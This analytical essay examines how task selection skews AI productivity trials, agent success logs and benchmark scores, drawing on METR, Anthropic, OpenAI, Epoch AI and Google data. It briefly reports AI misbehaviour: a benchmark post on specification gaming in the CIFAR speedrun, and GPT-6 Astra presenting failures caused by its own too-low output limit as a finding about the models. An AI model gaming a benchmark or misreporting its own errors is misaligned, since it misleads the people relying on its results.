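The people who refused to join are harder to account for because they supplied no tasks. METR believes it is missing data on the most active adopters of AI, who may be of most interest to anyone studying AI developers. A trial with one fixed task, like METR's pilot in November 2026, stops participants from withholding tasks, but people can still decline to take part.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tested the argument on METR's published data. AI cut task time by 6% over the whole sample. It cut time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%.

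TFD then considered a hypothetical case in which half the tasks and half the developers were missing. It assumed that the missing tasks would gain about seven percentage points more than the submitted ones (the difference between 12% and 5%) and that the missing developers would resemble the one with the largest gain. Averaging the real and hypothetical halves gives a saving of about 10% if only tasks are missing and about 29% for developers like the top one. These two savings average roughly 20%, or an uplift of 1.25.

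The difference between 12% and 5% weakly supports METR's case, since it again suggests that developers' forecasts carry some information. However, TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and gives no confidence intervals. The threshold also favours long tasks. A ten-hour task that AI might shorten to nine hours meets it, but a 50-minute task that AI might shorten to five minutes does not.

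TFD presents the 20% as a scenario, not an estimate. It could be too high. Assuming that half of all tasks are missing is generous, because METR's 30% to 50% counts every developer who withheld even one task. The largest gain among 57 developers is also probably partly due to luck. One participant in the first trial learned that their personal result could have been anything from a 200% slowdown to a 40% saving. The 20% could also be too low, because the scenario assumes only a slightly larger gain on missing tasks than on submitted ones, far below the savings that developers described.

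### What pushes the other way

METR's argument holds only if AI would have helped more on the withheld tasks than on the submitted ones. As when researchers choose which tasks to hand over to AI, withholding tasks for reasons unrelated to the gain would cause no bias, and withholding them because of badly wrong forecasts of the gain could reverse the bias. Both trials suggest that participants' forecasts were better than that, but neither has data on the withheld tasks.

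Even if a trial gives a lower bound on the percentage of time AI saves on coding tasks, the saving across a developer's whole job may be smaller. By Amdahl's law, an 18% saving on tasks that fill half of someone's working hours is only 9% overall if AI saves no time on the rest. Some developers also told METR that they now attempted different types of tasks that suit AI's strengths. The time saved on these new tasks can exceed the gain in value.

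Work done with AI may also differ in quality from work done without it. Some participants said that whether AI was allowed affected their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. The trial overstates the time saved if they worked less thoroughly with AI, and understates it if AI led them to add useful tests. In the first trial, reviewers' comments led to an average of 15 minutes of further work on tasks with AI and nine minutes on tasks without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

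Agents also make it hard to record hours worked. Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. If someone runs two tasks side by side for two hours and logs two hours for each, the total is four hours when only two passed, and AI looks half as fast as it was. Logging only the minutes spent typing prompts would make AI look faster than it was.

Being in a study can also change how people work with AI. The participant who held back daunting tasks had often lost AI's time savings by browsing social media while a prompt ran and not returning until long after it finished, but was more conscientious during the trial. For people with that habit, a trial could show a larger gain than they get on an ordinary day.

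Finally, developers who rely on AI may get slower without it. Becker and colleagues raised this possibility when the one participant with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor was faster with AI. A participant in the later trial compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If such developers are out of practice, their tasks without AI take longer than they would have a few years ago. The trial would then correctly measure how much they would slow down if they lost AI now, but overstate how much faster they have become since they started using it.

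METR still thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, mostly because of its conversations with participants. It calls its own trial data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Sampling error alone justifies that caution. The estimate of 4% less time is a poor lower bound on the speedup because the interval around it extends to 9% more time.

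## Why assisted gains and agent scores cannot be compared directly

An agent score averages success over tasks that an evaluator fixed in advance, while a success rate from daily use averages over tasks that people thought worth handing over. The same agent can get very different results on these two sets of tasks without any change in its ability, so one figure is not a reliable check on the other, even when both are for the same model.

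A hypothetical research team has 100 tasks of equal length. The agent succeeds on 90% of the 30 tasks whose results are easy to check and on 33% of the other 70. An evaluator who runs the agent on all 100 tasks counts 27 + 23 = 50 successes, for an agent score of 50%. The researchers, who know roughly what the agent is good at, give it all 30 of the easily checked tasks and only seven of the others. It succeeds on about 29 of those 37 tasks, so the success rate in the team's logs is 79%.

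The gap would be wider if the researchers could also spot which of the other 70 tasks the agent will manage. If all seven they picked succeeded, the success rate in the logs would be 92%. Test results suggest that success depends heavily on the task, even among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, a model from 2025, succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed in every run on another third. Its results varied between runs only on the remaining third. Its average success rate was roughly half, but someone who gave it only the tasks it always completed would never have seen it fail.

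### What a success rate leaves out

The time people save depends on more than how often the agent succeeds. Let $p$ be its success rate on some kind of task. Let $c$ be the time a person spends instructing the agent and checking its work, as a share of the time the task takes by hand. If a failed attempt is worthless and the person then does the task by hand, the average time, as a share of the original, is

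$$c + (1-p).$$

Handing over the task saves time only if $c$ is smaller than $p$.

If $c$ is 0.4, easily checked tasks take half as long when handed over as they do by hand (0.4 + 0.1), while the others take 7% longer (0.4 + 0.67). The team therefore has good reason to do most of the others by hand. If each task takes an hour by hand, the team finishes all 100 in about 85.5 hours, so the gain from access is 1.17 times, while the gain on handed-over tasks is 1.65 times. If $c$ were 0.1, every task would be worth handing over and the gain from access would be 1.67 times, but the agent score would still be 50%.

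According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), estimating research speedup from METR's benchmark results would require knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand. Measuring this would take a source as detailed as screen recordings. Doubling the length of task an agent can handle also would not double the degree of automation, because the agent would probably fail in more complex ways that take people longer to fix.

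An assisted gain and an agent score may measure different things even when both are multiples. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In the staff poll on the same model, the median gain was also four times, but staff were estimating how much more a person produces with the model's help. Anthropic warns against treating the 52 as a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved.

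### How evaluators choose their tasks

Evaluators want to run the same tasks on many models, so they prefer tasks with instructions that make sense on their own and results that a computer can score.

METR is unusually open about its choices. Its suite has about 230 tasks from about 80 families, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's results. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

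METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified to be fair to people and agents who start with no background. Professionals usually rely on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with a codebase, and METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

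By May 2026, the strongest models had reached the limits of METR's task suite. METR put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so a 16-hour time horizon does not mean that Mythos Preview can do two days of an experienced researcher's work.

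Benchmarks for machine-learning research tend to contain similar tasks. PostTrainBench tests how well agents can post-train other models, or train them further after the main training run. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* gives the top score as 51.1%. In the CIFAR speedrun, agents compete to train a small image classifier in the shortest time. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made marginal changes, such as shortening the training schedule. In both benchmarks, someone has already chosen the goal and the scoring method. Researchers usually choose goals themselves, and better scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that AI could do this for them.

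These requirements probably make benchmarks easier for AI than ordinary work, especially since AI companies train their models extensively on tasks that a computer can grade. But evaluators also choose tasks because they are hard, which lowers scores. METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. An agent score can therefore be higher or lower than the agent's success rate on a researcher's whole list of tasks.

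Even a modest change of tasks can affect the results. When METR updated its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) attributes the change to the new tasks, which probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty because METR had no rigid criteria for selecting them.

### Why agreement can mislead

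Similar success rates from a benchmark and a set of logs do not necessarily confirm each other, because both sources can be weighted towards the same easily checked work. Anthropic's staff preferred to hand over tasks that were well defined, separate from the rest of a project and quick to check, and METR looks for much the same features in benchmark tasks.

In this example, an evaluator builds a benchmark for the research team in which nine out of ten tasks are easily checked. The table shows the effect of changing only the agent's success rate on the other 70% of the team's work.

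| Success on the other 70% of the work | Success on all work | Success in the logs | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 84% | 87% |
| 33% | 50% | 79% | 84% |
| 10% | 34% | 75% | 82% |

Success on all work falls by half from the top row to the bottom, while the success rate in the logs falls by only nine points and the benchmark score by five. An analyst who saw the logs and the benchmark agree at around 80% would have little idea which row was closest to the truth.

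Several specialists suspect that agents really are better at easily checked work. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites Ryan Greenblatt's view that they do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. It also cites METR's suggestion that agents do better on MirrorCode, another coding benchmark, because its tasks have precise specifications or resemble the ones AI companies train on. The post tests explanations like these by using GPT-5.4 to score METR's tasks on about 25 traits. However, METR's suite contains only automatically graded tasks, so such a test can't compare them with other kinds of tasks.

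### Success rates in Anthropic's logs

Anthropic has published success rates for its Claude Code sessions at four levels of difficulty, from trivial to open-ended. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag in about two hours, which would normally take two to three days.

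A Claude model counted a session as a success only if the agent had clearly succeeded at the user's tasks without requiring corrections. This standard sounds stricter than the one in METR's transcript study, where the judge tended to assume success if the user left without complaining. But it still depends on what users notice during the session. If an engineer accepts code with a hidden bug, the judge may well count the session as a success.

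Sorting sessions by difficulty removes part of the selection effect. If engineers begin handing over more trivial tasks, the average success rate over all sessions may rise, but the success rate for open-ended tasks needn't change. Engineers can still select among tasks of the same difficulty, however. An engineer who has ten open-ended problems and gives Claude the four most promising adds only those four to the figures. Deng of METR made the general point that high success rates in transcripts are not evidence about tasks people don't attempt with AI.

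Anthropic cautions that changes in workloads can cause short-term fluctuations in the rates, but such changes are unlikely to explain the whole 50-point increase. If Claude's abilities had stayed the same, and it solved some open-ended problems 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, the more solvable problems would have had to grow from a fifth of sessions to more than four-fifths to produce that increase. The 76% is harder to interpret because it may be well above the rate Claude would achieve if staff gave it every open-ended problem they had.

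### Moments when the researcher went astray

In another test, Anthropic selected the cases itself. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had started on a detour, gave various models the work up to that point and prompted them for the next step. A separate Claude model, given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025.

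Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement, because it deliberately picked moments where the human's choice had room for improvement. This selection affects the result. In a footnote, Anthropic reports that it repeated the test at 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, to check the judge for bias. At those moments, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

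How often a model would win across all such decisions depends on how often researchers go astray. If a share $d$ of their decisions are detours like the 129, and the rest are like the 127, the model's suggestion wins

$$0.64\,d + 0.20\,(1-d)$$

of the time. If one decision in ten is a detour, that comes to 24%. For the model to win half the time, researchers would have to go astray in 68% of their decisions. This is a rough calculation, since many moves are neither strong nor mistaken, and Anthropic gives the 20% for "the models" without singling out Mythos Preview. The result at strong moments may also be a little harsh on the models, since a suggestion as good as the researcher's might not count as better.

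The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models faced the same moments. The model's advice would help researchers at the right moment, but people on a detour usually don't know it yet. If they followed the model at every step, they would replace many strong moves with worse ones, so the 64% does not show that researchers should follow its advice.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

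Epoch AI has tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly. It began in February 2026 with *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which one researcher tried to automate his own work and the AI failed every task. In a larger round in October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and about as much context as a new hire (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

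The two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on Epoch AI's grading rubrics, but this isn't a success rate like the one in Anthropic's logs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if a human had submitted them. The success rate was therefore zero if we count only work that was acceptable without revision.

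Newer models did not change that verdict in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own staff. One of those two, Fable 5.2, had just set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

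Some of the contrast between these results and Anthropic's 76% comes from how Epoch AI chose its tasks, rather than from one organisation being much too optimistic about AI or the other much too pessimistic. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. When AI becomes good enough at a task, people start handing it over, which adds successes to their logs, while Epoch AI's test drops the task. If the chart task had stayed, Fable 5.1 would probably have passed at least one task.

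Removing tasks that have become easy is a reasonable way to keep a test useful. In a job advert for someone to build a suite of real-world tasks, Epoch AI asks for "challenging tests" and for updates as AI improves. But a suite maintained this way cannot show what share of the organisation's work AI can do, because it omits the work that AI already does.

Epoch AI's test still covers work that most benchmarks leave out. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involved judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered graph where a human designer made a simple chart. The gap between the two kinds of work fits the suspicion that benchmarks favour easily checked work, although 11 tasks from one organisation are too few to measure that gap.

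### Human correction and split tasks

Success in daily use can exceed an agent score even without selection, because the user can correct the agent. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in Epoch AI's October test, it set the limit on output length too low for the models it was evaluating, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models. A researcher working alongside it might have noticed the empty answers and raised the limit, and the agent could then have succeeded at the same task.

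People also split tasks up. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* cites polling that found people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. If an agent completes each of four steps 80% of the time, and failures at different steps are unrelated, a benchmark that requires all four steps to succeed would record a 41% success rate. If a researcher instead hands over the steps one at a time and repairs any that fail, the logged success rate will be 80%, even though the researcher handed over the entire task.

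An evaluator can separate the effects of selection and human help by running the agent alone on the tasks that people handed over. In the 100-task example, the agent working alone succeeds on 50% of all tasks and 79% of the handed-over ones. If help from researchers raised success on the handed-over tasks to 95%, assisted success would exceed the agent's score on all tasks by 45 points. Selection would account for 29 of those points and human help for 16.

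Anthropic's session success rates exclude some of the help engineers give, since a session that required corrections doesn't count as a success. The rates still reflect any work engineers did before the session to divide up the work and write a good prompt.

### Reweighting a benchmark

If a benchmark covers every kind of work but in the wrong proportions, an analyst can reweight it:

$$S = \sum_k w_k\, s_k$$

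Here $s_k$ is the agent's success rate on tasks of kind $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of people's working time that such tasks take up without AI. In the middle row of the table above, the benchmark score was 84% because easily checked tasks made up nine-tenths of the benchmark. Weighting them at their true share of 0.3, and the others at 0.7, gives the correct figure, 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.33 = 0.50.

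The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the benchmark has 100 tasks, only ten represent the other 70% of the work, and those ten largely determine the result. Sampling error alone would give the corrected estimate a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 70%.

Reweighting also requires the benchmark's tasks to resemble real tasks of the same kind. Matching them on length alone would not be enough, because GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks of about two hours and always failed on others. New weights change a score only if success varies with whatever the analyst weights by. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate and the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software work. So weighting those jobs by price would leave the score about the same.

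If a benchmark leaves out a kind of task, the analyst has no success rate for it to put into the formula. If the evaluator had included only easily checked tasks, the analyst would know that the agent succeeds on 27 of the team's 30 easily checked tasks, but would know nothing about the other 70 tasks. The agent's score on all 100 could be anywhere from 27% to 97%, and adding more easily checked tasks to the benchmark would not narrow that range. Guessing the missing success rate from other kinds of work is risky. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision.

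A first step is to list the kinds of work that exist. The task descriptions in the US government's O\*NET database are too broad. One of its tasks for computer scientists, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch AI split a task wherever AI might automate its parts at very different times. Reweighting needs such divisions so that one success rate can represent a whole kind of task.

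The ratings are subjective, and an analyst would still need to measure how AI performs on each task and how much of researchers' time the task takes. The list is already useful for finding gaps in benchmarks. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. It argues that the benchmarks behind METR's time horizons miss many of the complexities of research.

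## How selection shifts as AI becomes more capable

As agents improve, people give them harder tasks, so the success rate in the logs can stay level even while the agents get much better. The rate can also change when the agents have not, because people have become bolder or more cautious about which tasks they delegate.

### A moving boundary

Suppose a person's tasks range evenly in difficulty, $d$, from 0 to 10, and an agent of capability $c$ succeeds with probability

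$$p = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{2c}\right).$$

The agent always succeeds at the easiest tasks, succeeds half the time when $d = c$, and always fails once $d$ reaches $2c$. The person knows these odds and hands over every task where the agent has at least a 50% chance of success.

Delegating a task to an agent breaks even at a 50% chance of success if instructing the agent and checking its work take half as long as doing the task by hand, and a failed attempt is worthless. If all tasks also take equally long by hand, the time saved can also be calculated.

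| Capability $c$ | Tasks handed over | Success in the logs | Score on a fixed set of all tasks | Gain on handed-over tasks | Gain from access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 75% | 20% | 1.33× | 1.05× |
| 4 | 40% | 75% | 40% | 1.33× | 1.11× |
| 8 | 80% | 75% | 69% | 1.33× | 1.25× |
| 20 | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 1.60× | 1.60× |

From the first row to the third, capability quadruples and the score on the fixed set more than triples, but success in the logs stays at 75%. In all three rows, the person hands over tasks whose chances of success range from 100% down to 50%, and the average is halfway between. The gain on handed-over tasks stays at 1.33 times for the same reason. The person runs out of harder tasks to add only when $c$ reaches 10, and from then on the logs and the fixed set give the same figure.

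The fixed set also becomes less informative at that stage, because doubling capability again, from 20 to 40, would raise the score only from 87.5% to about 94%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve.

The success rate in the logs also depends on how likely success must be before people hand over a task. If they require a probability of at least $t$, the logged success rate averages $(1+t)/2$ as long as some tasks remain too hard to hand over. If checking the agent's work becomes easier and $t$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the logged success rate drops from 75% to 60%, even though the agent is the same and the person is better off.

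Sorting tasks by difficulty recovers most of the trend, so Anthropic's rise to 76% on open-ended sessions is more informative than an overall average would be. Some selection remains within each difficulty level. For example, suppose a level contains the tasks with difficulty between 3 and 5. At $c = 4$, the person hands over only the easier half, and the logs record 56% success, although the agent would succeed on 50% of the full set. At $c = 8$, the person hands over all of them, and the logs correctly record 75%. The logs therefore show a rise of 19 points when the true rise is 25.

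Real agents are much more uneven than this, and no single number describes what they can do. Anthropic's research on how people use Claude does support the assumption that success falls with difficulty, since the success rate was lower for tasks that would take a human longer. People chose which tasks to bring, but that selection should, if anything, make this pattern look weaker, because people leave out the long tasks they expect Claude to fail.

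### Claude Code at Anthropic in 2025

Between February and August 2025, Anthropic's staff moved towards harder tasks in Claude Code, as the model predicts. Anthropic rated the complexity of sessions from 1 (a basic edit) to 5 (expert work lasting weeks or months). The average rose from 3.2, typical of fixing a Python import error, to 3.8, typical of building and tuning a caching system. The share of sessions spent on new features rose from 14% to 37%, and the share spent on design or planning rose from 1% to 10%.

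People also intervened less. On average, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a session rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

Better AI is one explanation, and users' growing familiarity with the tool is another. Claude Code launched in February 2025, according to The Decoder, so the earlier sessions come from people who had only just started using it. Some of them would probably have given it harder work by August even if Anthropic had never updated it. The data also cover only shares of use, so a tenfold rise in the share of planning sessions does not mean that staff did less planning by hand.

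The staff survey allows a rougher test of the table's most surprising result, that the gain on handed-over tasks stays the same. Respondents recalled that a year earlier they had used Claude in 28% of their work and were 20% more productive for it. By August 2025 the figures were 59% and 50%. If the shares refer to the work as it would have been without AI, a 20% gain means that Claude cut the 28% to about 11% of the original hours, a speedup of 2.5 times on that work. The same calculation for August gives 2.3 times. If the shares instead refer to the hours actually worked, with AI in use, the speedups are 1.7 and 1.8 times. On either reading, the implied gain on Claude-assisted work hardly changed, so almost all the improvement came from using Claude for more of the work.

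These are self-reports, one recalled from a year earlier, and the respondents may not have had either definition in mind. But tracking only the speedup on assisted tasks would have suggested that little changed at Anthropic that year.

### OpenAI's success rates in 2026

OpenAI groups the tasks its researchers give to agents by how long each would take a person. From March to October 2026, agents' success rate without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours (The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026)).

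Those rates are below 50%, so OpenAI's researchers delegate many tasks that the person in the model would keep. They can do this because a task can still succeed if someone intervenes when the agent stalls. OpenAI found that, in the six months before its September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention.

The mix of tasks changed over the year, so the rise may partly reflect better choices about what to hand over. This effect could be large. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks (work on the software that runs a trained model). If a team hands over only these two kinds of task, and checks grow from a fifth of the total to half, its success rate rises from 36% to 52% with no change in the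 agents. Such a shift is plausible because OpenAI named run monitoring as one of two categories that grew notably between January and August.

But tasks of the same length could also have become harder, as in the example with difficulties from 3 to 5. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly hand over higher-level work. If the two-to-four-hour tasks of October were harder than those of March, then the rise in success from 23% to 46% understates the agents' improvement. Success rose at both lengths, so it is hard to believe that the agents didn't improve, but the results don't show how much of the 23-point rise is due to better agents.

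A change in who uses AI can reverse a trend toward more complex tasks. Anthropic staff's Claude sessions grew more complex during 2025 as the models improved. The Decoder reports that by February 2026, outside customers' use of Claude had become simpler but more varied, with the ten most common tasks falling from 24% to 19% of traffic in three months. The models were still improving, and customers' use most likely became simpler because newcomers bring simple requests.

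### When AI takes part in nearly everything

At the leading laboratories, almost all tasks now involve AI. The tasks still differ in whether AI only takes part in them or runs them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. It uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, where 4 means AI completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a human supervises. In August 2026, Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the measured work and leading 26% of it, up from under 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

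The selection formula gives very different results for these two shares. In the worked example with perfect judgement, people handed over half their tasks, and the typical gain on those was 75% above the typical gain on all tasks. The excess would have been only 15% if they had handed over 90%, and about 140% if they had handed over 26%. So a gain measured on all the tasks Claude is involved in is now close to representative of Anthropic's work, while a gain measured on the tasks Claude leads is about as unrepresentative as before.

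The 26% figure also needs careful interpretation. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and documents, sorted them into 378 detailed categories, and had Claude investigate how staff did each kind. A separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Because the list was drawn up in July, it covers the new tasks, which lean towards what AI does well.

The index weights tasks by human working time, and the result depends heavily on whether that means today's hours or the hours the work would take without AI. If the weights are today's hours, a task's weight shrinks as AI takes it over. Suppose Claude makes the work it leads five times faster and does not speed up the rest. Work that fills 26% of today's hours would then have filled 64% of the hours needed without AI. If the weights are already hours without AI, the work's share of those hours is 26%.

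Google's figures fit the same pattern. AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

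The 75% and 88% figures are compatible because the first measures who typed the code and the second measures whether the agent could have finished alone. A change counts towards the 88% whether the human wrote half of it or sent one correction, so that figure could stay the same for a long time while the human's contribution shrinks.

The share of changes at Google that need a human could also fall even if people there did the same work as before. If 880 of 1,000 changes need a human, and agents then make 200 small automatic fixes that nobody would have made before, the share drops from 88% to 73%.

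By the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was saying that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). Things may have changed in the two months since October's finding, but both claims could also be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to each advance without advances coming faster than before, for instance if they are also getting harder to find.

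Even after people hand all their existing work to AI, the logs remain unrepresentative because they also include work that people would not do without AI. In the last row of the first table, 40 hours of work takes 25 hours with AI. If the person fills the other 15 hours with the easiest possible tasks, which take half as long with AI, the logs gain tasks that would have taken 30 hours without it, all certain to succeed. The logs then show 93% success, compared with 87.5% on the fixed set. The uplift is 1.75 times on the expanded set and 1.60 on the fixed set. At $c = 2$, the same calculation gives 1.10 and 1.05.

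### Costlier trials and odder leftovers

A participant who submits a 40-hour list of tasks to a coin-toss trial has to do about half of it without AI. In the model, the participant loses an average of one hour as a result at $c = 2$, four hours at $c = 8$ and seven and a half at $c = 20$. Some developers refused to join METR's second trial for this reason, and METR expects such effects to "only get more dramatic" as capabilities and expectations rise.

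OpenAI's November survey asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up to have frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI. If 40% is the most a respondent would give up, and output is proportional to headcount, that respondent thinks agents make a team 1.67 times as productive. A researcher who believes this would want a lot of money to work without agents.

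If participants withheld every task on which AI would cut the time needed by more than 40%, they would withhold 4% of their tasks at $c = 2$, 16% at $c = 8$ and 40% at $c = 20$.

| Capability $c$ | Tasks withheld | True saving on all work | Saving the trial finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 5% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 16% | 20% | 15.2% |
| 20 | 40% | 37.5% | 32.5% |

The error grows from under two percentage points to five, but shrinks from a third of the true saving to about an eighth. Withheld tasks may therefore distort the headline figure less than METR's warning suggests, provided that people still take part. If the participants who would save the most stay away, the distortion is greater, and this effect can't be seen in the table.

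The tasks people keep for themselves also become less typical. In the model, the average difficulty of all tasks is 5, but the average for tasks a person still does alone is 6 at $c = 2$, 7 at $c = 4$ and 9 at $c = 8$. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its own researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

Inventing new training methods may be part of that remainder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, after experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. The test covered only one technique, and the boundary between human and AI work is moving here too. In interviews by OpenAI, staff credited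 humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

This drift distorts comparisons of how long a laboratory's staff take on tasks with and without AI. If harder tasks take longer, the average time for unassisted tasks will rise every year because the easy ones have left the group. AI's advantage would then appear to grow even in a year when AI did not improve.

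### Slow to notice, slow to stop

The analysis so far assumes that the person knows how likely the agent is to succeed at each task. In practice people have to find this out, and when the agent improves, they don't automatically know which new tasks it can do.

Many of the engineers Anthropic interviewed in 2025 started with simple requests and gradually moved to harder ones. One compared this to using Google Maps first for unknown routes, then for mostly familiar ones, and finally for the daily commute. A new model may be released before this process is complete.

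Suppose capability doubles from 4 to 8 overnight, and people go on handing over the same tasks as before.

| Situation | Tasks handed over | Success in the logs | Gain from access |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 4$, people know the odds | 40% | 75% | 1.11× |
| $c = 8$, people have not yet noticed | 40% | 87.5% | 1.18× |
| $c = 8$, people have caught up | 80% | 75% | 1.25× |
| $c = 4$, people hand over too much | 80% | 50% | 1.00× |

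The success rate in the logs first jumps to 87.5%, then falls back to 75% as people try harder tasks. People are learning to use the agent properly during this decline, but an analyst could easily mistake it for a fault in the agent. The share of tasks people hand over keeps rising for months after the agent's capability stops improving, which an analyst could take for continuing technical progress.

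OpenAI's usage data seem to show this kind of lag. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) reports that a few people are comfortable running many agents, while most use them sparingly and hesitantly. By October, the median had risen to $2,400. If the typical researcher quadrupled their use in about two months, they could probably have handed over a good deal of work earlier.

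Other explanations are possible. OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers, and some of them may have little use for a dozen agents. Newer models may also have justified part of the increase. Spending doesn't measure benefit, so the heaviest users may be the ones overusing agents.

The Decoder also reports Anthropic's finding that people get better results the longer they have used Claude. They may have learned to write better prompts or which tasks to give it, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it and left the sample. Only better prompts would raise success on a fixed list of tasks.

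The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake. People who treat an agent of capability 4 as if it had capability 8 hand over 80% of their tasks, but half of those tasks fail and they save no time. They look as advanced as the people in the row above if measured only by the share of tasks they hand over.

People may use AI out of habit or because management wants them to. Yu and colleagues found that people who had started with a chatbot kept using it for easy tasks. Meta aimed for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Such a target gives engineers a reason to use an agent even where it wastes time, so a rising share of assisted work becomes weak evidence that the agents are getting better.

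If people habitually give an agent the same 80% of tasks regardless of its capability, their logs work like a benchmark. The success rate rises from 50% to 75% as capability goes from 4 to 8, which accurately reflects progress on those tasks. The logs are least informative about progress when people judge the agent's chances of success perfectly.

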